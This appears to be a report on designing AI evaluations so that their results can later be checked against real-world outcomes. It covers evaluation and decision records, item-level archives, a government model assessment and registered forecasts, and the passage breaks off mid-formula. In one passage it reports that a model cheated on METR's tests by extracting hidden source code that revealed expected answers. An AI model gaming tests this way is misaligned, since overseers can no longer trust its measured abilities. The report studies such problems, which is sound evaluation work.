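# Designing AI evaluations made for decisions so that their results become validation evidence

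## Why evaluations made for decisions rarely become evidence about evaluation

An AI evaluation is a structured test of an AI model, or of a product built on one, to learn what the model can do, how it tends to behave and what harm it might cause. Most of the debate concerns large general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024), which draws on interviews with 16 experts, describes two common methods. In benchmarking, testers give a model a standard set of questions or tasks and score the results so they can compare it with other models. In red teaming, people deliberately attack a system to find its flaws. The institute found no agreed definition of "evaluation". Some people count only tests of the model itself, while others include studies of its effects on users after release.

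A decision-driven evaluation is a test run to inform a particular decision, usually by a deadline. For example, a developer has to decide whether to release a model next week, or a public body has to choose between two products before a tender closes. An official may have to decide whether a model belongs in a stricter legal class. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) notes that Article 51 of the EU AI Act names benchmarks among the indicators for classifying models by systemic risk.

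Governments are adding more such tests. A White House order asks companies to share previews of powerful new models with the US government before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Officials finalized the voluntary testing framework in August 2026, but Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that they had disclosed neither the document nor the testing metrics. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Without the metrics, outsiders cannot later check whether a good result meant anything.

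### What a deadline does to a test

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators often get days rather than weeks with a new model. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* (miclchen) lists the testing periods that developers and evaluators had made public. The UK's AI Security Institute had three working days with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and the evaluation group METR had three weeks with OpenAI's GPT-5. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most systemic risks. An AI model compiled miclchen's list and miclchen only spot-checked it, so individual entries may be wrong.

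Time matters because a model seldom shows everything it can do at the first attempt. Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators with more time can design tests for the specific model, rerun them, and adapt and debug them. Evaluators in a hurry may miss a dangerous ability or overstate one. Sometimes they give no verdict. According to the company document that miclchen quotes, Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, offered no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time.

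Scoring also becomes harder when a model behaves unexpectedly and a decision is due. METR's (2026) evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is an example, although METR does not attribute the difficulty to a deadline. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, at which the model succeeds half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested on the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40). Discarding the cheating attempts raised the estimate to 71 hours (13 to 11,400), and counting them as successes raised it above 270 hours.

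METR considered none of these numbers robust. It still concluded that the model fell short of the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework, basing that judgement on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The published account is brief, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve it, though METR says their review changed none of its conclusions.

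All this may have been good enough for the question at hand, but it is of little use for learning about the test. The verdict did not rest on the time horizon, so learning later that the verdict was right or wrong would not be evidence for or against the time horizon as a measure.

### Validity belongs to the conclusion

In educational and psychological testing, validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of a score for a proposed use, so a test is not valid or invalid in itself. Salaudeen and colleagues give the example of a model that correctly answers 15 of 20 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. From the same 75% score, one person concludes that the model can also solve linear algebra questions from a textbook, and another that it has reached the mathematical reasoning of a human expert. The first conclusion goes only a little beyond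 the evidence, but the second goes far beyond it. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a version of this work for policymakers, reduces the check to what someone claims, what they tested, and what evidence connects the two.

A widely held view ties validity to how results are interpreted and used. It suits decisions better than the view of some theorists that validity is a property of the instrument. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) sets out a procedure for applying the widely held view, in which evaluators state the intended inference, list the conditions under which it would hold, then narrow the inference to what the evidence supports. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) warns about combining separate findings. Even if a developer's benchmark score on questions about supplied texts and a firm's own study of AI-written memos are both sound, it does not follow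 that the benchmark predicts the quality of the memos.

A release decision usually rests on a conclusion about the future, for instance that a model with certain filters will give dangerous medical advice in fewer than one conversation in a million. Validation evidence is evidence that a test result supports a conclusion of this sort, or the decision that someone draws from it. (The word "validation" also has a narrower use. Schwartz, in *Measuring What Matters*, keeps it for checking that a system meets specified requirements, much as a teacher marks answers against a key.)

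The SAT, the American college admission test, shows what the main kinds of validation evidence look like in practice.

Evidence from test content concerns whether the questions cover the right material. The College Board, which runs the SAT, used surveys of school and college curricula to decide what to test. Similarly, evaluators can check whether an AI safety test's prompts resemble situations in which the model could do harm.

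Evidence from internal structure shows whether the parts of a test relate to one another as its scoring requires. A single total makes more sense if people who do well on one part tend to do well on the others. Among enrolled students, scores on the SAT's reading and writing section had a correlation of 0.58 with scores on its mathematics section, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. An AI benchmark's average score alone is not enough to run this check.

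Evidence that relates scores to outcomes matters most for decisions. In *Validity of the SAT® for Predicting First-Year Grades and Retention*, Westrick, Marini and colleagues (2019) matched SAT scores with first-year grades for 223,858 students who entered 171 colleges in 2017. The colleges supplied the grades through an online service, and College Board looked up the scores in its own database. Students who scored between 800 and 990 had a first-year grade average of 2.50, compared with 3.51 for those who scored 1400 or more.

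Within colleges, the correlation between SAT scores and college grades was 0.32. Westrick and colleagues raised it to 0.51 with a standard statistical correction, because the students a college enrols have a narrower spread of scores than all test takers, which weakens the correlation. These figures measure predictive validity, which is how well a result obtained now predicts a later outcome. They also found that adding the SAT to high school grades raised the corrected correlation with college grades from 0.53 to 0.61. College Board has an interest in a good result, but the method is right. A similar question about added value applies to AI tests, since the previous model's record already gives some idea of how the next one will behave.

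### Reliability is a different property

A reliable test gives much the same result when testers run it again on the same model, swap in similar questions or ask a second person to score the answers. Even this is hard to achieve in safety testing. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks for *Between Rigor and Reality*. One, who worked on mental health, described using training sessions, group discussions and several rounds of labelling to get clinical experts to agree on what counts as harm. Another regarded safety as inherently subjective, so disagreement between raters may be a real feature of the subject. A third called reliability "a necessary but not sufficient condition for validity."

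A worked example shows why it is not sufficient. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly or wholly on pass-or-fail proportions. They propose adjusting such rates for how common each kind of request is in real use:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence of the request

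On one benchmark, Anthropic's older model Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of requests concerning self-harm and 84.8% of those concerning sexual content. In WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, self-harm had a prevalence of 0.05% and sexual content 5.93%. Multiplying each prevalence by the share of requests not refused gives about one unrefused request in 90,000 for self-harm and one in 110 for sexual content. (The paper prints a lower figure for sexual content, which does not match its own inputs.) Testers could get identical refusal rates every time they repeated the test and still be wrong by orders of magnitude about what users will encounter. Unrefused requests are also only a proxy for harm.

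Testers can check an evaluation's reliability before a release, using only the model and some time. They cannot check its predictive validity until the outcome is known, so someone has to come back later and compare the results with what happened.

### Why a good-enough result teaches so little later

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an "evaluation gap" between performance in tests before release and performance in the real world. It cites error-prone models that scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable ones, which implies that some harms surface only in use. To find out which tests have this weakness, researchers need to pair old results with later outcomes. College Board could pair scores with college grades because it had kept each student's score, the same students went on to college, grades were the agreed outcome, and colleges reported them. AI evaluation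 usually lacks most of these conditions.

Every benchmark run produces item-level data, a record of each question or task with the model's response and score, but *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) observes that testers routinely discard it once they have computed the totals. Suppose a model fails 3% of a safety test and users later report bad advice about drug doses. The 3% figure alone can't show whether the test missed the problem or gave a warning that people overlooked. Item-level data could, by showing whether the failures clustered in the medical questions.

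The model changes too. The Ada Lovelace Institute stresses that small changes to an application can alter a model's behaviour unpredictably and may override its safety features. Evaluators sometimes test an early snapshot rather than the version released to the public, and companies later replace the released version. Charnock and colleagues therefore want evaluators to keep access to the same model after a newer version replaces it, so that others can repeat the test. Once the old version is gone, nobody can rerun the test on it to find out whether the test or the model was at fault.

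In many cases nobody named an outcome. One of the developers whom Li and colleagues interviewed complained that a good or bad score on a safety benchmark has no clear consequence. An outcome here is something observable after the decision, such as a rate of misbehaviour in use or a reported harm. It needs a denominator, called the exposure, which is the amount of use in which the outcome could have occurred. Forty complaints in ten thousand conversations is a much higher rate than forty in a billion. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) warns that information about exposure and failures may be impossible to recover if developers did not collect it from the start.

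People also do not return to check. One developer in the study by Li and colleagues had published a benchmark online and presented it at a conference, but did not know whether anyone used it. Interviewees who had worked in industry said that consequential decisions there rest on internal red teaming, user logs and user feedback, not on published benchmarks. Five interviews cannot establish how common this is, but if it is typical, the people who build public tests never see the outcomes, while the companies that have the outcome data have little reason to report on the tests. More testing time would not fix this, because even a thorough and highly reliable six-month evaluation could leave nothing to compare with a later outcome.

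### The chain from a hurried test to a better one

The remedy is a sequence of steps, most of them cheap compared with the test itself:

1. **Record.** The evaluators write down the model version, the settings, the item-level data and the scoring method. Together these form the evaluation record.
2. **Archive.** They store the record where other people can find and reanalyse it after the decision.
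3. **Forecast.** Before release, they predict a named outcome for a stated amount of exposure, fix the rule for scoring the prediction, and freeze both. The result is a registered forecast.
4. **Decide.** The decision-makers note what they decided, by what threshold, and which safeguards they added. This note is the decision record.
5. **Observe.** Someone counts the outcome and the exposure after release.
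6. **Compare.** Analysts set the outcome beside the forecast and the original results, item by item where they can.
7. **Revise the test.** Test-makers keep the parts that predicted something and change the rest before the next model arrives.

This sequence does not delay the decision. Drug regulators already use a similar one for accelerated approval, in which a medicine reaches patients on provisional evidence and its maker must confirm the benefit afterwards.

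Researchers have proposed most of the steps, but usually only one or two at a time. For recording, *Evaluation Cards* (2026) extracted 730 recommendations from 52 studies and consolidated them into a framework that runs from the design of an evaluation to its publication. The paper on item-level data covers the archive and includes a working example, OpenEval. For forecasting, OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reruns old conversations with a new model to estimate how it will behave in use. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) covers part of the forecast and part of the decision. It proposes that evaluators register the harm categories, the rates they aim to detect, the sampling strategy and the decision criteria before anyone decides on deployment, so that they cannot redefine success afterwards. For observation, *When Compliance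 Data Masquerades as Evaluation* recommends that developers and regulators plan the outcomes and exposure data before a system goes live.

*Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a joined proposal. It recommends that evaluators compare pre-deployment results with post-deployment monitoring and use the differences to recalibrate the early tests. In its example, a benchmark shows that AI-written code works, monitoring then shows that users often misunderstand and misapply it, and the test-makers add a test of how legible the code is. The paper also cites a precedent from medicine, where reports of race-based device failures in a US incident database informed later guidance on who should take part in trials.

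This loop covers observation, comparison and revision, but it lacks a frozen forecast and a decision record, which weakens the comparison. Without a forecast, almost any number of incidents can seem roughly consistent with the test result. An analyst who finds few incidents also needs the decision record to tell whether the model was as safe as its score implied or whether the developer, alarmed by the score, had added strong filters before release.

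## What to record and how to store it

An analyst who returns to an evaluation after a year or two will have questions that the testers did not foresee. By then the developer may have withdrawn the model, and the testers may have moved to other work. Some facts, such as the model's release date, will still be easy to find, but others disappear within days of the test, so a team working to a deadline should save those first.

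### The evaluation record

Seven fields are enough for a minimum evaluation record.

| Field | What to write down | Later question it answers | Can someone fill it in later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Dated name or file fingerprint; numerical precision | Did users get the model that the testers had tested? | Sometimes, from the developer's release logs |
| Access route | Developer's service, hosting company or own servers; active filters | Did the behaviour come from the model or from the software around it? | Sometimes, from server logs |
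| Prompts and tools | Full prompts, agent software, sampling settings | Would another set-up have changed the result? | Yes, if the files survive |
| Effort | Time and computing budgets, methods tried, failed attempts | Did the model lack the ability, or did the testers fail to bring it out? | Budgets perhaps, failed attempts rarely |
| Item-level data | Every question, response and score | Which questions gave a warning? | No, once the model has gone |
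| Scoring method | Code, grading instructions, rules for refusals and cheating | Would another scoring rule have predicted the outcome better? | Code often, graders' judgement calls rarely |
| Departures from plan | Dropped tests, failed runs and changes, with reasons | Did the testers choose what to report after seeing the scores? | Rarely, and only from memory |

Failing to record the model version or access route can ruin a comparison. In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) reran fourteen benchmarks from HELM, a testing package from Stanford, on three older open models and compared the results with HELM's official records question by question. On one reasoning benchmark, Pythia-6.9B gave blank answers and scored zero in the official records, but gave real answers and earned a low score in the rerun.

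The model had answered the first time too, but each answer began with a line break. The software treated this as a signal to stop and trimmed the answer to nothing before scoring it. The official run had apparently gone through a hosting company, Together AI, while the rerun used different software locally. Batzner and colleagues could work this out only because HELM's detailed run files and source code had survived. They could not explain some smaller differences in Pythia's answers. The copy of the model, its numerical precision or the software that ran it might have caused them, but the surviving evidence was not enough to tell which.

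Testers also need to keep the text of each question, or at least its hash, a short code calculated from the text that changes if the text does. In a benchmark about matching product listings, the official run and the rerun used the same 1,000 question numbers but had no questions in common, because an update to a data-processing library had changed the order of the rows from which the benchmark drew its questions. Anyone who matched the answers by number would have compared answers to different questions. Batzner and colleagues caught the problem because they matched questions by hash.

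Prompts and tools matter most when the model works as an agent, using tools and carrying out a task in steps. CORE-Bench Hard tests whether agents can reproduce the computations in published research. In results that Batzner and colleagues collected, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 77.8% with the agent software Claude Code and 42.2% with another program, CORE-Agent. The older Opus 4.1 scored 42.2% with Claude Code and 51.1% with CORE-Agent. Which model scored higher depended on the program, so an analyst who did not know which program the testers had used could not say which model was better.

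Sampling settings belong in the record but are easy to overlook. Many models choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. On a factual-knowledge benchmark run at a high temperature, a rerun matched the official scores on only about 92% of the scored pairs for each of the three models. Without a record of the temperature, someone might mistake the differences in the other 8% for a change in the model.

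The effort field records elicitation, the testers' work to draw out what a model can do. It should include failed and abandoned approaches, because the log of the final run will not contain them. If a model later turns out to have an ability the test missed, this field is the main way to tell whether the test was poor or the testers ran out of time.

Scoring is the easiest field to repair later, provided that the item-level data exists. METR, for example, applied different scoring rules to the same attempts to get its differing time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, and anyone with the transcripts could apply another. The scoring rule must still accompany the number, because the same metric name can refer to different calculations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. Batzner and colleagues report a perplexity of 5.47 for Llama-2-7B from one script and 8.79 from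 another. The model's predictions were equally good in both cases, but one script averaged over tokens (the word fragments that models process) and the other over words.

A team with almost no time should save the raw logs and write a page of notes on effort and departures from the plan. It can tidy the format and describe the benchmark after the deadline.

### The decision record

The decision record has four fields: the question, the threshold, the decision and the safeguards. Suppose a city council is thinking of buying a chatbot to answer tenants' questions about housing. Its question is whether the chatbot can reply without staff checking each answer. It sets a threshold of no more than four serious errors in 200 test questions. The test finds nine, six of them about evictions. The council buys the chatbot anyway but sends all eviction questions to staff. A year later, tenants have made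 few complaints.

An analyst who had only the test score might conclude that the test overestimated the danger. The decision record shows that the council had removed the topic behind most of the errors. The analyst can then use the item-level data to compare complaints with errors on the remaining topics, where the test found only three errors. The record also shows that the council overrode its own threshold, which matters to anyone studying whether such tests influence decisions.

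The decision is usually easy to reconstruct later from a contract or a release date. Software settings may show which safeguards were in place, but companies change these settings often and may not keep the old versions. An unrecorded threshold can't be recovered, because people who already know the score tend to remember a threshold that fits what they did. The council should write down the threshold before the test, together with any registered forecast. Afterwards it should note which results it relied on, as METR did for GPT-5.6 Sol.

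Public purchasing is a good place to start keeping such records because the buyer already has to document its choice. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests AI models for the US government. According to NIST, CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, a federal purchasing agency, to support AI evaluation during procurement.

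### What individual answers reveal about a test

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* uses its own archive, OpenEval, to argue for item-level data. OpenEval holds more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to more than 160,000 test items, but the number of models per dataset ranges from 11 to 252.

OpenEval organizes its records by test item. Each item's record contains the original question, the reference answers, the benchmark's name and version, and the responses, each from one model in one configuration. The archive stores the original question separately from the input the model received, because testers often add instructions or examples. Each response can have several scores, so scores from a new method do not overwrite old ones.

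Two simple statistics, both from the study of human exams, can then help find faulty items:

difficulty index of an item = average score on the item ÷ maximum possible score

discrimination of an item = correlation, across models, between the score on that item and the total score on all the others

A high difficulty index means an easy item, despite the name. Discrimination shows whether models that do well on the rest of the test also do well on this item. If it is near zero, the item does little to distinguish stronger models from weaker ones. If it is negative, stronger models tend to do worse on the item, which may mean the question is ambiguous or the answer key is wrong.

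The OpenEval team calculated both statistics for 567 items from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, using 66 models from before November 2023. One item had a discrimination of 0.84, but others had values close to zero or below. The team did the same for 1,000 items from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor, using 72 models from after June 2024. A smaller share of these items discriminated poorly, as MMLU-Pro's designers had intended, but some weak items remained even though experts had reviewed them. Many others had become too easy for current models, and an item that every model answers correctly cannot help predict which model will cause trouble.

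These estimates depend on which models were tested. To see how much, the team drew 1,000 random samples from a larger pool of 122 models. On average, the new estimates correlated with the originals at 0.99 for difficulty and 0.97 for discrimination. That is reassuring, but AI models often share training data and ancestry, so 122 models provide less independent evidence than 122 students would.

Item-level data can also show whether a benchmark measures the ability it is named for. Task 15 of bAbI is supposed to test basic deduction. A typical item states that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, then asks what Emily is afraid of. The OpenEval team used factor analysis, which groups questions that models tend to get right or wrong together. If the task measured only deduction, the groups should not depend on the correct answer. But all 240 items with the answer "sheep" fell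 into one group, and 326 of the 332 with the answer "wolf" fell into another. The score therefore partly measures which animal a model tends to name.

In the same kind of analysis of MMLU-Pro, models appeared to differ along four dimensions instead of one, which the researchers labelled multi-step quantitative reasoning, recall of specialist facts, conceptual understanding, and applied judgement about cases. Questions from a single subject, such as psychology, could fall under different dimensions. The labels are tentative because GPT-5 proposed them after reading the 100 most typical questions for each dimension, and the researchers then revised them. To check the dimensions, the researchers compared scores on each one with scores on two other benchmarks. As expected, scores on the quantitative dimension broadly followed scores on hard science and mathematics questions.

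This matters for prediction because an average over four abilities may predict an outcome poorly even if one of them predicts it well. Researchers can't test this with OpenEval alone, because its analyses compare scores with other scores and the archive contains no outcomes from real use.

Publishing all this could let models score well from memory, because developers train them on text from the internet, and the published questions may end up in that text. The OpenEval team replies that developers can filter out test questions more easily if they know them, and that outsiders can use item-level data to investigate suspicious scores. This is a good answer for developers who want to keep their training data clean, but it offers less protection against those who don't, because detection comes after the contamination and is seldom conclusive.

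The team also proposes safeguards. Test-makers can hold back some items for later retests and compare scores on the public and secret items, adjusting for difficulty. They can limit access to registered researchers who accept conditions on use. They can also delay publication for a fixed period, such as one evaluation cycle. Delay suits validation because researchers must wait for outcomes before they can compare them with test results, and by then the items may be too easy to be worth protecting.

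Another option is to publish scores for each item without the text. Those scores would have been enough to find the weak MMLU items and to discover that the bAbI items fall into groups, but explaining the groups required the answers.

### How Every Eval Ever stores a result

OpenEval is built around the item, whereas Every Eval Ever, the archive that Batzner and colleagues describe, is built around the evaluation run. It also takes results for which only an average survives. Its creators designed the format with structured feedback from about 40 researchers and looser comments from about 110 more. The record of a run has up to five blocks:

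- Source: who reported the result, whether they ran the test or copied the number from a paper or leaderboard, and whether they are the model's developer.
- Model: a standardized name, plus the hosting service or local software that ran it.
- Configuration: settings such as the temperature and the maximum length of a response.
- Results: each score with its uncertainty and its meaning. A score of 0.31 may be good on a measure of toxic language, where lower is better, and poor as a share of programming tasks solved.
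- Item-level data: an optional companion file with every question, response and score, including an agent's use of tools.

A contributor usually starts with a converter, a program that translates the log from existing test software into this format. Converters exist for HELM, the widely used lm-eval-harness, and Inspect, which the UK's AI Security Institute developed. If the log includes individual answers, these three converters can also write the companion file. Volunteers have added other converters for public leaderboards.

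A validation program then checks that the required fields are present and that each entry has the right type, and it warns about likely duplicates. Contributors can run it on their own computers before they submit, and a maintainer reviews each submission before adding it to the archive. The program checks only form, so a wrong score in the right format would pass this check.

Few fields are required. If a contributor does not know the temperature, the record shows it as missing, rather than showing a default value that a later reader might mistake for a fact. Accepting incomplete records lets the archive include old results that a stricter standard would exclude, so it has grown quickly. By May 2026 it held more than 200,000 results, covering 22,235 models, 2,273 benchmarks and 31 reporting formats.

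The drawback is that many records are incomplete. When Batzner and colleagues weighted the 31 formats equally, an average of 23% of records included the temperature and 27% included the hosting service. Of all individual results, more than 98% lacked the hosting service. Accepting gaps makes sense for results that someone copies from a three-year-old paper, but it is much harder to justify for a test that is running now, when the tester has the settings on screen.

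Nobody may edit a record once the archive has accepted it, because other people's analyses may already depend on it. To fix a mistake, a contributor adds a new record, and the two versions are linked to each other. If the source data was faulty, maintainers mark the record as retracted and give a reason, but they do not delete it. The maintainers had not yet had to settle a dispute when they published these rules, so it is not yet clear how well the rules work in one.

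The archive also keeps results that contradict each other. The older Meta model LLaMA 65B scored 63.7 on MMLU with the test software HELM and 48.8 with another package, lm-eval-harness. Both results are legitimate, so Every Eval Ever stores both and names the software in each record. A government that had set a threshold of 55 would have reached opposite conclusions depending on which software it used. A later analyst who found only one of the scores would have no reason to doubt it.

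The largest part of the record takes testers little time, because the test has already produced the responses and a converter can handle the format. Testers still have to check and upload the record and write the notes that software cannot produce. Over time, a shared archive also saves other people work, although it saves less in computing costs than it might seem. Batzner and colleagues estimate that rerunning everything in the archive would cost about $221,000 with a mid-priced model, which is less than a dollar per result, assuming that each benchmark has 1,000 short questions. Agent tests cost far more, and a single run of Opus 4.1 on CORE-Bench Hard cost $412. If the developer has withdrawn the model, nobody can rerun the test.

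Every Eval Ever has no dedicated field for a decision, so an organisation would have to keep its decision record elsewhere and copy the archive's identifier for each evaluation into it.

### What Evaluation Cards add

A file of settings and scores is little use to an official who has ten minutes to read it. *Evaluation Cards* describes a layer on top of Every Eval Ever that links each result to a description of the benchmark and details of the model. The layer also replaces vague labels with a full path. For example, "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" becomes an accuracy score on the advanced section of a particular 500-question version of MATH, as reported by a particular index.

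Each card then shows whether the record has the basic settings needed to rerun the evaluation, how complete the documentation is, who reported the score, and whether scores from different sources are comparable. Researchers can open a detailed view that lists the missing settings. The default view puts the same information in plain language, such as a warning that nobody documented how the testers prompted the model.

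The team applied the cards to about 102,000 public results. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the record lacked at least one basic setting needed for a rerun. In the 180 cases where both the developer and an outsider had reported on the same model and benchmark, the developers' reports contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' reports contained 16.6% of them on average.

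For 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result, so readers can rarely check one source against another. Where several organisations had reported on the same metric, their scores differed by more than the team's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. Some of those gaps may be due to chance, because the threshold doesn't account for variation between runs.

The field for a link to a preregistration, a plan that researchers publish before they begin, was empty for every benchmark in the collection. The cards do not record the details of such plans, which are left to separate registries. As a result, readers of the public record can almost never tell whether testers departed from their plan.

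### A government evaluation checked against the two records

CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 shows how much of a record a careful evaluator already publishes. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026, as an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download and run it. CAISI (2026) completed its assessment on July 8 and published it on July 17. (The centre now has a new name, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.) The table compares CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) with the fields of the evaluation record and the decision record.

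| Field | What the report supplies | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The FP8 version, which stores the model's numbers at reduced precision | A fingerprint of the downloaded files |
| Access route | CAISI's own cloud servers, with chip types; which safeguards were active | The name of the software that ran the model |
| Prompts and tools | The mathematics prompt in full; the agent software | Most other prompts; the values of the sampling settings |
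| Effort | Token and message budgets; the number of public attacks tried | Staff time; approaches that failed |
| Item-level data | Averages with standard errors | Individual questions, responses and scores |
| Scoring method | A description of the metric for each benchmark | Code for private tests; the names of the AI models that graded answers |
| Departures from plan | A note that one comparison score is an estimate from part of a test | A plan to compare with |
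| Question | To assess the model and compare it with earlier ones | A decision that the answer would inform |
| Threshold, decision, safeguards added | Nothing | All three |

The report documents access and effort well. CAISI explains that it chose the FP8 version because Z.ai seems to serve that version to its own users, and that it reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to rule out errors in its set-up. It printed a prompt that Z.ai recommends for mathematics and noted that scores were 5–10% lower without it. It also disclosed that it tested the abilities of three US models with some safeguards switched off. Anyone who later compares the results with outcomes will need that detail, because the public versions of those models have the safeguards on.

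Other gaps would take little effort to close. For the temperature and several other settings, CAISI writes only that it used the values the developer recommended. If Z.ai edits its recommendations, nobody will be able to recover those values from the report. The report's date is also unreliable. The report is dated July 8 but quotes Z.ai's stock market value as of July 17, so someone must have changed it after July 8. Under the rules of Every Eval Ever, the change would have produced a second record linked to the first.

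The lack of a plan matters more. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro two months earlier, CAISI (2026) stated that it had committed to its overall set of benchmarks in advance, so it had not picked them for their results. That set included ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. CAISI also explained why it had left two benchmarks out of its cost comparison, one of them because of technical problems with a run. The GLM-5.2 report omits ARC-AGI-2 and adds a new cyber benchmark without explaining either change. The reason may be mundane, but readers can't tell a routine update from a choice made after seeing the scores.

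The new cyber benchmark, ExploitBench, also shows why the scoring method and the tools must be recorded with the score. It tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. CAISI rebuilt the test in Inspect and reported the share of all possible attack steps that each model achieved, which was 21.4% for GLM-5.2. *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai's page for the next model, describes running ExploitBench in Claude Code and crediting the model with any step it achieved in at least one of three revisions. Compared with counting one revision, that rule can raise a score but not lower it. A reader who compared Z.ai's score for GLM-5.3 with CAISI's for GLM-5.2 could mistake the effect of a different method for progress.

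An average of 21.4% could also mean that the model made a little progress on every flaw or succeeded fully on a few. The second pattern would be more worrying and would lead to a different forecast about real attacks. In its later evaluation of the Chinese model Kimi K3, CAISI published the number of tasks on which each model reached each milestone. These counts are less detailed than item-level data, but they distinguish the two patterns without revealing how any attack works.

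CAISI has itself observed that many AI evaluations do not state precisely what they measured. By that standard, the GLM-5.2 report is well above average. A competent team could use it to repeat much of the public part of the test. But the report names no decision, so no one could use it to find out whether the test led to a good one.

### Hazardous transcripts and restricted archives

Some of the missing material should not be public. One private benchmark CAISI used consists of sensitive biology questions, which GLM-5.2 answered more often and in more detail than the US models did. CAISI did not check whether the answers were accurate. The transcripts might be nonsense, but publishing them would be reckless because they might also contain real help for someone planning an attack.

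Even scores without text can be dangerous. A list of the harmful topics a model helps with most would show attackers which model to download, and a developer cannot recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

Destroying the transcripts would also be a mistake, because without them no one can check whether the test gave a warning. It is sensible to split the record into a public part and a restricted archive. The public part can contain the model version, access route, settings, effort, averages and departures from plan, while the archive can hold the prompts, responses and detailed scores. OpenEval's proposals for registered researchers and delayed release would suit the archive, with stricter identity checks and no release date for material that stays dangerous.

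Outsiders need some assurance that nobody has altered the locked part. Every Eval Ever has a field for a checksum, which is a hash of the whole companion file. An evaluator could publish the checksum on the day of the decision and keep the file itself secret. A researcher who gained access years later could recalculate the checksum and confirm that the file had not changed. This does not prove that the original file was complete or truthful, but it does keep anyone from quietly changing it after an embarrassing outcome.

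For the most sensitive data, researchers could send their analysis code to the archive and receive only the totals. Staff would have to check the code and the results, since a badly designed query can reveal individual answers. NIST reports that CAISI has signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for analysing data without seeing it. Any such archive also needs money and staff for as long as outcomes keep arriving, which may be well beyond the legal retention period.

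Restricted archives of this kind are still mostly a proposal, and *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* acknowledges that nobody has yet shown how well its safeguards work in practice. The open archives consist mainly of public benchmarks. About 71% of the runs in Every Eval Ever come from alphaXiv, a website for reading and discussing research papers, and another 12% come from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data. The archive's list of source organisations includes no government testing body. Its format allows private datasets, so the obstacle is not technical. Confidential government tests are among those most likely to influence a release or a restriction, but they are largely absent from the archives where researchers could learn whether such tests work.

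## Registering a forecast before release and checking it afterwards

A test score, such as a refusal rate, does not by itself predict how often users will get a harmful reply. To learn from the outcome, evaluators have to turn the score into a falsifiable prediction before anyone sees the outcome.

### What a forecast has to settle in advance

The council that bought a chatbot for its tenants and kept eviction questions for staff could register a checkable forecast such as "Of the chatbot's replies to tenants between 1 March and 31 May, about 2%, and almost certainly between 1% and 3%, will contain a serious error. Two housing officers will judge a random sample of 2,000 replies, using the attached instructions." A forecast that "serious errors will be rare" would not be checkable.

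The second version names the outcome, the population, the time window and a rate with its uncertainty, and it fixes how the outcome will be measured. If the council left any of these open, it could later make the forecast look correct by picking the most favorable month or counting complaints instead of errors. The council should also choose in advance a scoring rule and a simple rival forecast to beat, such as last year's error rate. A correct forecast of 2% is less impressive if the old chatbot also made serious errors in 2% of its replies.

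The uncertainty in a forecast is easy to understate. Suppose testers find three bad replies in 200,000, a rate of 1.5 per 100,000. The standard 95% interval runs from about 0.3 to 4.4, but it covers only sampling error. Real users may ask different things, and the live product may run on different software. The forecaster's own record is the best guide to this wider uncertainty. A team whose past forecasts were often wrong by a factor of two should publish intervals at least that wide. Forecasters are well calibrated if their stated rates match the observed rates on average and their 90% intervals contain the outcome about 90% of the time.

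To prevent later changes to a forecast, evaluators can deposit it in a public registry that records the date, such as the Open Science Framework. This adds little work for a team that plans its tests properly, since the framework behind *Evaluation Cards* already lists the protocol and scoring among the things to settle before a run.

### Two ways to score a forecast

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened, counting 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not, averaged over all cases. The negative log-likelihood measures how surprising the outcome is if the forecast is right. If K of N replies are bad and the forecast rate is p, then:

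Brier score = [K × (1 − p)² + (N − K) × p²] ÷ N

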